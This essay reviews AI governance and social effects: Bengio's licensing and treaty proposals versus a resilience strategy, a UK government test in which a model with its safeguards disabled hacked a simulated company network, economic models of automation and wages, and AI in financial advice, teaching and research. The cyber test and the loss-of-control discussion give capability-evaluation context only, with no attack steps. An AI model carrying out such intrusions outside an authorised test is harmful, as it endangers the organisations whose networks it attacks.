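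Bengio anticipated some of this. He wanted the laboratories to be independent of national and commercial interests and to accept audits under internationally agreed rules. He also saw that licences could protect the largest companies from competition, and proposed that many licence holders should have a duty to spread the benefits. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) goes further and counts the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk, alongside loss of control and chaos caused by weak actors.

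These safeguards depend on governments agreeing to share oversight of a technology with obvious military uses. The IAEA is only a partly encouraging precedent, because it inspects how countries use nuclear material but does not run their defence research. Bengio's answer is coherent, but it depends on international trust that he says is missing.

### The case for resilience

Restrictions on AI would also extend the power of the state, which is one reason the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) oppose the more drastic ones. They wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, but their objections also apply to several of Bengio's proposals.

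An essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Bengio's licences and bans would do the first two, but they would not bypass normal lawmaking if legislatures passed them, as he hopes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting the spread of AI would be burdensome and would not work for long. The basic techniques of AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control what companies and researchers may publish, and tighten those controls with each advance. One discovery that made training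 much cheaper could make the controls ineffective, a weakness Bengio also sees in controls on chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators would get help finding flaws in their systems. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, which helps whether or not an attacker has used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have long been better than people at detecting software flaws. These tools were freely available, and defenders gained a great deal from them.

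Bengio's testimony already included some of this, such as closer monitoring of biotechnology companies, so the two positions overlap on misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about a system that nobody can stop, and protecting hospitals well would only partly address that danger. Their plan also depends on governments being good at ordinary policymaking. They admit that the US federal government is not, and that its record on resilience has been poor.

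A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute has since made the matter more urgent. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, built without deliberate weaknesses. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

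The result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with older tools, which find flaws but don't plan and carry out an entire attack. It also supports Bengio's view that abilities can arrive faster than laws. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show how the public version would do against a well-defended company. It also isn't evidence about loss of control, since the model was doing what the testers had asked.

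Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have wished. Better-defended networks would be useful under either policy, but they take time to build, and restricting the most capable models could provide some of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access might help in the short run. They expect the delay to last months, whereas Bengio's treaty would have to hold for years.

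## Essays on work, education, science and professional advice

Leslie, Perini and Bengio all want governments to steer AI. Some economists also want to steer it, but to protect jobs, and they would start by persuading researchers to stop building machines that imitate people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that this would be a mistake. Their essay very probably belongs to the special issue. The three economists, all at the University of Toronto, first published it with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and set out the full argument in an October 2023 working paper.

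### How automating one worker's skill can help another

The essay is partly a reply to Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford. In the Turing test, a machine succeeds if it can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this ideal has encouraged researchers to pursue automation, in which a machine does a task in a worker's place. He calls the likely result, a concentration of wealth and power, the "Turing Trap". He would prefer augmentation, which makes a worker more capable, and benchmarks for tasks no person could do alone. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes a similar point about schools, arguing that developers have automated grading when they could have helped teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

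Agrawal and colleagues reply that the same program can both automate and augment work. If it automates a skill that few people have, it may augment everyone who lacked that skill. It then lowers the skill premium, the extra pay that workers earn for having a scarce skill.

Their model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's, describes a job with two tasks. Only specialists do the first task well, anyone can do the second, and each product needs both. In an invented example, a specialist spends an hour on each task and makes a product worth $100. Anyone can earn $20 an hour elsewhere, and there are two generalists for every specialist. Generalists are so bad at the first task that no firm in the industry hires them. Specialists earn between $20 and $50 an hour, depending on how scarce they are and how well they bargain.

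Now an AI system takes over the first task for $20 per product. Each worker can spend both hours on the second task, enough for two products. But splitting up a job reduces output, because people learn from doing both parts and someone has to coordinate them. If it halves output, each worker still makes one product in two hours, worth $80 after paying for the AI. Firms competing for workers would pay $40 an hour. That doubles a generalist's pay, while a specialist who used to earn $50 loses $10 an hour and the whole premium over generalists.

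In the paper's notation, AI is profitable for firms if (1 − β)(1 − c) > w. Here β is the share of output lost by splitting the job, c is the cost of the AI per product and w is the hourly wage elsewhere, with the value of a product set at 1. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the wage of 0.2.

The result depends on the number of generalists. Without them, the specialists' pay could still fall from $50 to $40, and nobody would gain. Acemoglu's version of the model has only specialists, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that it can produce Brynjolfsson's trap. Even if AI is too expensive to adopt, an employer can use the threat of adopting it to bargain down a specialist's pay.

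The model overstates the benefit to workers in two ways. It counts all the wages generalists earn in the industry as new, though in the example they already earned $20 an hour elsewhere. It also takes the price of AI as given, but a supplier without competitors could raise that price from $20 to almost $60 per product, leaving workers with little more than $20 an hour and keeping most of the gain. Leslie and Perini's concern about concentrated power is therefore also a reason to doubt that workers would benefit.

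The economists' best example is the London taxi. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets called the Knowledge, and most studied for three or four years. Navigation was the scarce skill, but phones now give anyone a good route for free. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have combined digital maps with automated dispatch, so almost anyone who can drive and has a car can do the work. Taxi drivers' pay has fallen, as Brynjolfsson would predict, while many other people have been able to take up the job. Whether those people are better off depends on what they earned before and how much of each fare the company keeps.

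The essay opens with a much less encouraging story. Almon Strowger, a 19th-century American undertaker, allegedly believed that a telephone operator was diverting his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. He invented an automatic switch, and the operator's job, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared. Connecting calls was not a rare skill, so automating it did little to open the work to others.

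It therefore matters more whose skills AI replaces than whether it replaces any. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Michael Webb, who found that verbs common in machine learning patents, such as "predict" and "classify", are also common in the tasks of relatively well-paid workers. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) presents a different model, in which robots replace low-skill workers and AI replaces high-skill ones. In that model, AI lowers the skill premium if it is a closer substitute for high-skill workers than low-skill workers are.

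Agrawal and colleagues conclude that policymakers should judge AI by its effects on pay and jobs and stop trying to favour augmentation over automation. Goldfarb still holds this view, according to the notes for the podcast *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*.

### Employment since the essay

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The estimate allows for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or rising. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their work.

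These results challenge Agrawal and colleagues' argument, because the distinction they wanted policymakers to drop helped predict which jobs would shrink, and the least experienced workers lost most. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from practice. If so, AI may be making experience more valuable and formal training less so. But payroll data on exposed occupations would miss people who used AI to enter another line of work, and those are the people the model predicts will gain.

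In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found much less change in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could reliably finish a day's programming, so they are a poor guide to 2026. In August 2025, Gans wrote more hopefully that the early data looked much as one would expect if AI and workers were strong complements.

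The evidence doesn't yet show whether to expect the trap or the transformation, but it suggests that any transformation won't automatically start with the people who most need opportunities.

### Financial advice

Good financial advice is expensive, so it seems a natural area for LLMs to make a scarce skill more widely available. Lo and Ross use it as their main example in *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (August 2024), which may or may not be part of the special issue. Their abstract identifies four challenges for LLMs, which they think also apply to medicine, law, psychotherapy and most other professions. A model must have expertise in the field, tailor it to the user, be trustworthy by the user's own ethical standards, and comply with regulation.

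In Ross's slides, a 24-year-old doctoral student asks Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, about planning for retirement. Suppose a chatbot tells her to start early and put a little into a low-fee index fund each month. That is sound general advice, so it shows some expertise. But if the advice doesn't account for her debts, she may invest money that should first go toward paying off a credit card charging 20% interest. If the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the fund, she also has reason to doubt that the advice is in her interest, and fluent writing would hide both problems from her.

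A human adviser with a fiduciary duty must by law act in a client's best interests and disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission. In Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, an account of a 2026 talk, Lo points out that a chatbot has no such duty. If a model traded ahead of its customers, he says, it would "not go to prison". Better advice would not give a chatbot this duty, because the duty comes from the law.

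The answers have improved. Lo asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, what to do after losing more than a quarter of one's life savings in the stock market. Its advice was neutral in tone and reasonable, except for one suggestion that would have been wrong for most investors. The answer from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, began with sympathy, and Lo said the results "blew me away". He now thinks models are close to personalising advice properly, if they don't already. He still considers them weak at arithmetic and at reducing tax, but OpenAI has released stronger models since then, and a chatbot can run a program to do the arithmetic.

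Lo's comparison is an expert's impression, not a test of whether clients end up with more money. The sympathetic tone may also have a drawback, since a frightened investor is probably more likely to follow bad advice from a chatbot that seems to care.

Lo wants rules on who is liable for bad advice, and complains that such guardrails "do not exist". In the meantime, he tells users to ask a model why they might be wrong, make it state its assumptions and have rival models criticise its answer. These checks are sensible but work best for people who already know some finance. Clients without that knowledge have a greater need for an adviser who is legally liable for mistakes.

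### Teaching and assessment

The special issue's editors also asked whether generative AI was putting unsustainable pressure on teaching. HDSR had published one answer in January 2024, four months before the issue's editorial. In *What Should Data Science Education Do With Large Language Models?*, Tu, Zou and colleagues (2024) expected data scientists to write less code and spend more time directing and checking analyses by LLMs. They compared this change to a software engineer becoming a product manager, and wanted courses to put more emphasis on critical thinking and knowledge of other fields.

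*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (Bray, 2024) describes a course in which groups of students learn different parts of an analysis from different custom chatbots, then teach each other. For homework, students work through problems with a chatbot's guidance and hand in a record of the conversation. The instructor can then see how a student reached an answer as well as whether it was right.

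A chatbot's design can affect how much students learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version that offered teacher-designed hints, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. But on an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than students who had used neither. The tutor largely avoided this harm. Many students had apparently been asking the ordinary chatbot for answers.

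A carefully designed AI tutor can improve learning as well as avoid harm. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a custom tutor with well-taught physics classes for 194 Harvard undergraduates. Each student used the tutor for one topic and attended a class for another. The typical learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students spent less time. They were tested soon after the lessons, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered months later. The participants were also unusually capable students.

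Both experiments used models from 2023. Later models solve much harder problems, which improves a good AI tutor but also makes it easier for students to hand in work without learning from it. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* treats this more as a problem of validity than of cheating. If a chatbot can write a convincing essay, a good essay is no longer evidence that the student understands the subject, even where the rules allow AI. The university tells teachers to grade the parts of the work that students can't delegate to AI.

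Supervised handwritten exams are a simpler solution, but Gans, an economist who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, called the "blue books" that American universities use for them a bad idea. He has a commercial interest because he started a business that brings AI into college teaching. Bastani and colleagues' results are a good argument for keeping some exams without AI, since scores on practice problems alone would not have shown the harm.

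### Research and publication

*How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023) presents differing views from four groups of researchers. One thought working with an LLM was not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. Another considered LLMs overhyped and often misused, and preferred specialised tools that are easier to interpret. A third emphasised openness about how researchers use LLMs, and the fourth wanted people to remain responsible for deciding what scientists should investigate.

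Since then the models have become much more useful. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports on a panel of four scientists who described using AI to write papers and code, search huge datasets and speed up research by, in their own estimate, as much as ten times. The systems made errors, so experts still had to supervise them closely.

Using generative AI to do research faster does not always make the research better. Aiken and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who hand over literature reviews, data collection and analysis to AI may never learn a subject well enough to form good hypotheses or interpret results. The existing rewards for publishing a lot could make this worse. Universities that can't afford the best tools might also fall further behind.

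The danger is smallest where checking a result is much easier than finding it. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a formally written proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Few other sciences have such a test. A computer can't confirm from a manuscript alone that an experiment happened as described.

A proof checker also cannot determine who deserves credit. Suppose a biologist discusses unpublished results with a chatbot, and another team using the same chatbot later publishes much the same finding. The model might have reached it independently, or the developer might have trained a newer version on the biologist's conversation. A reader of the published result could not tell which had happened.
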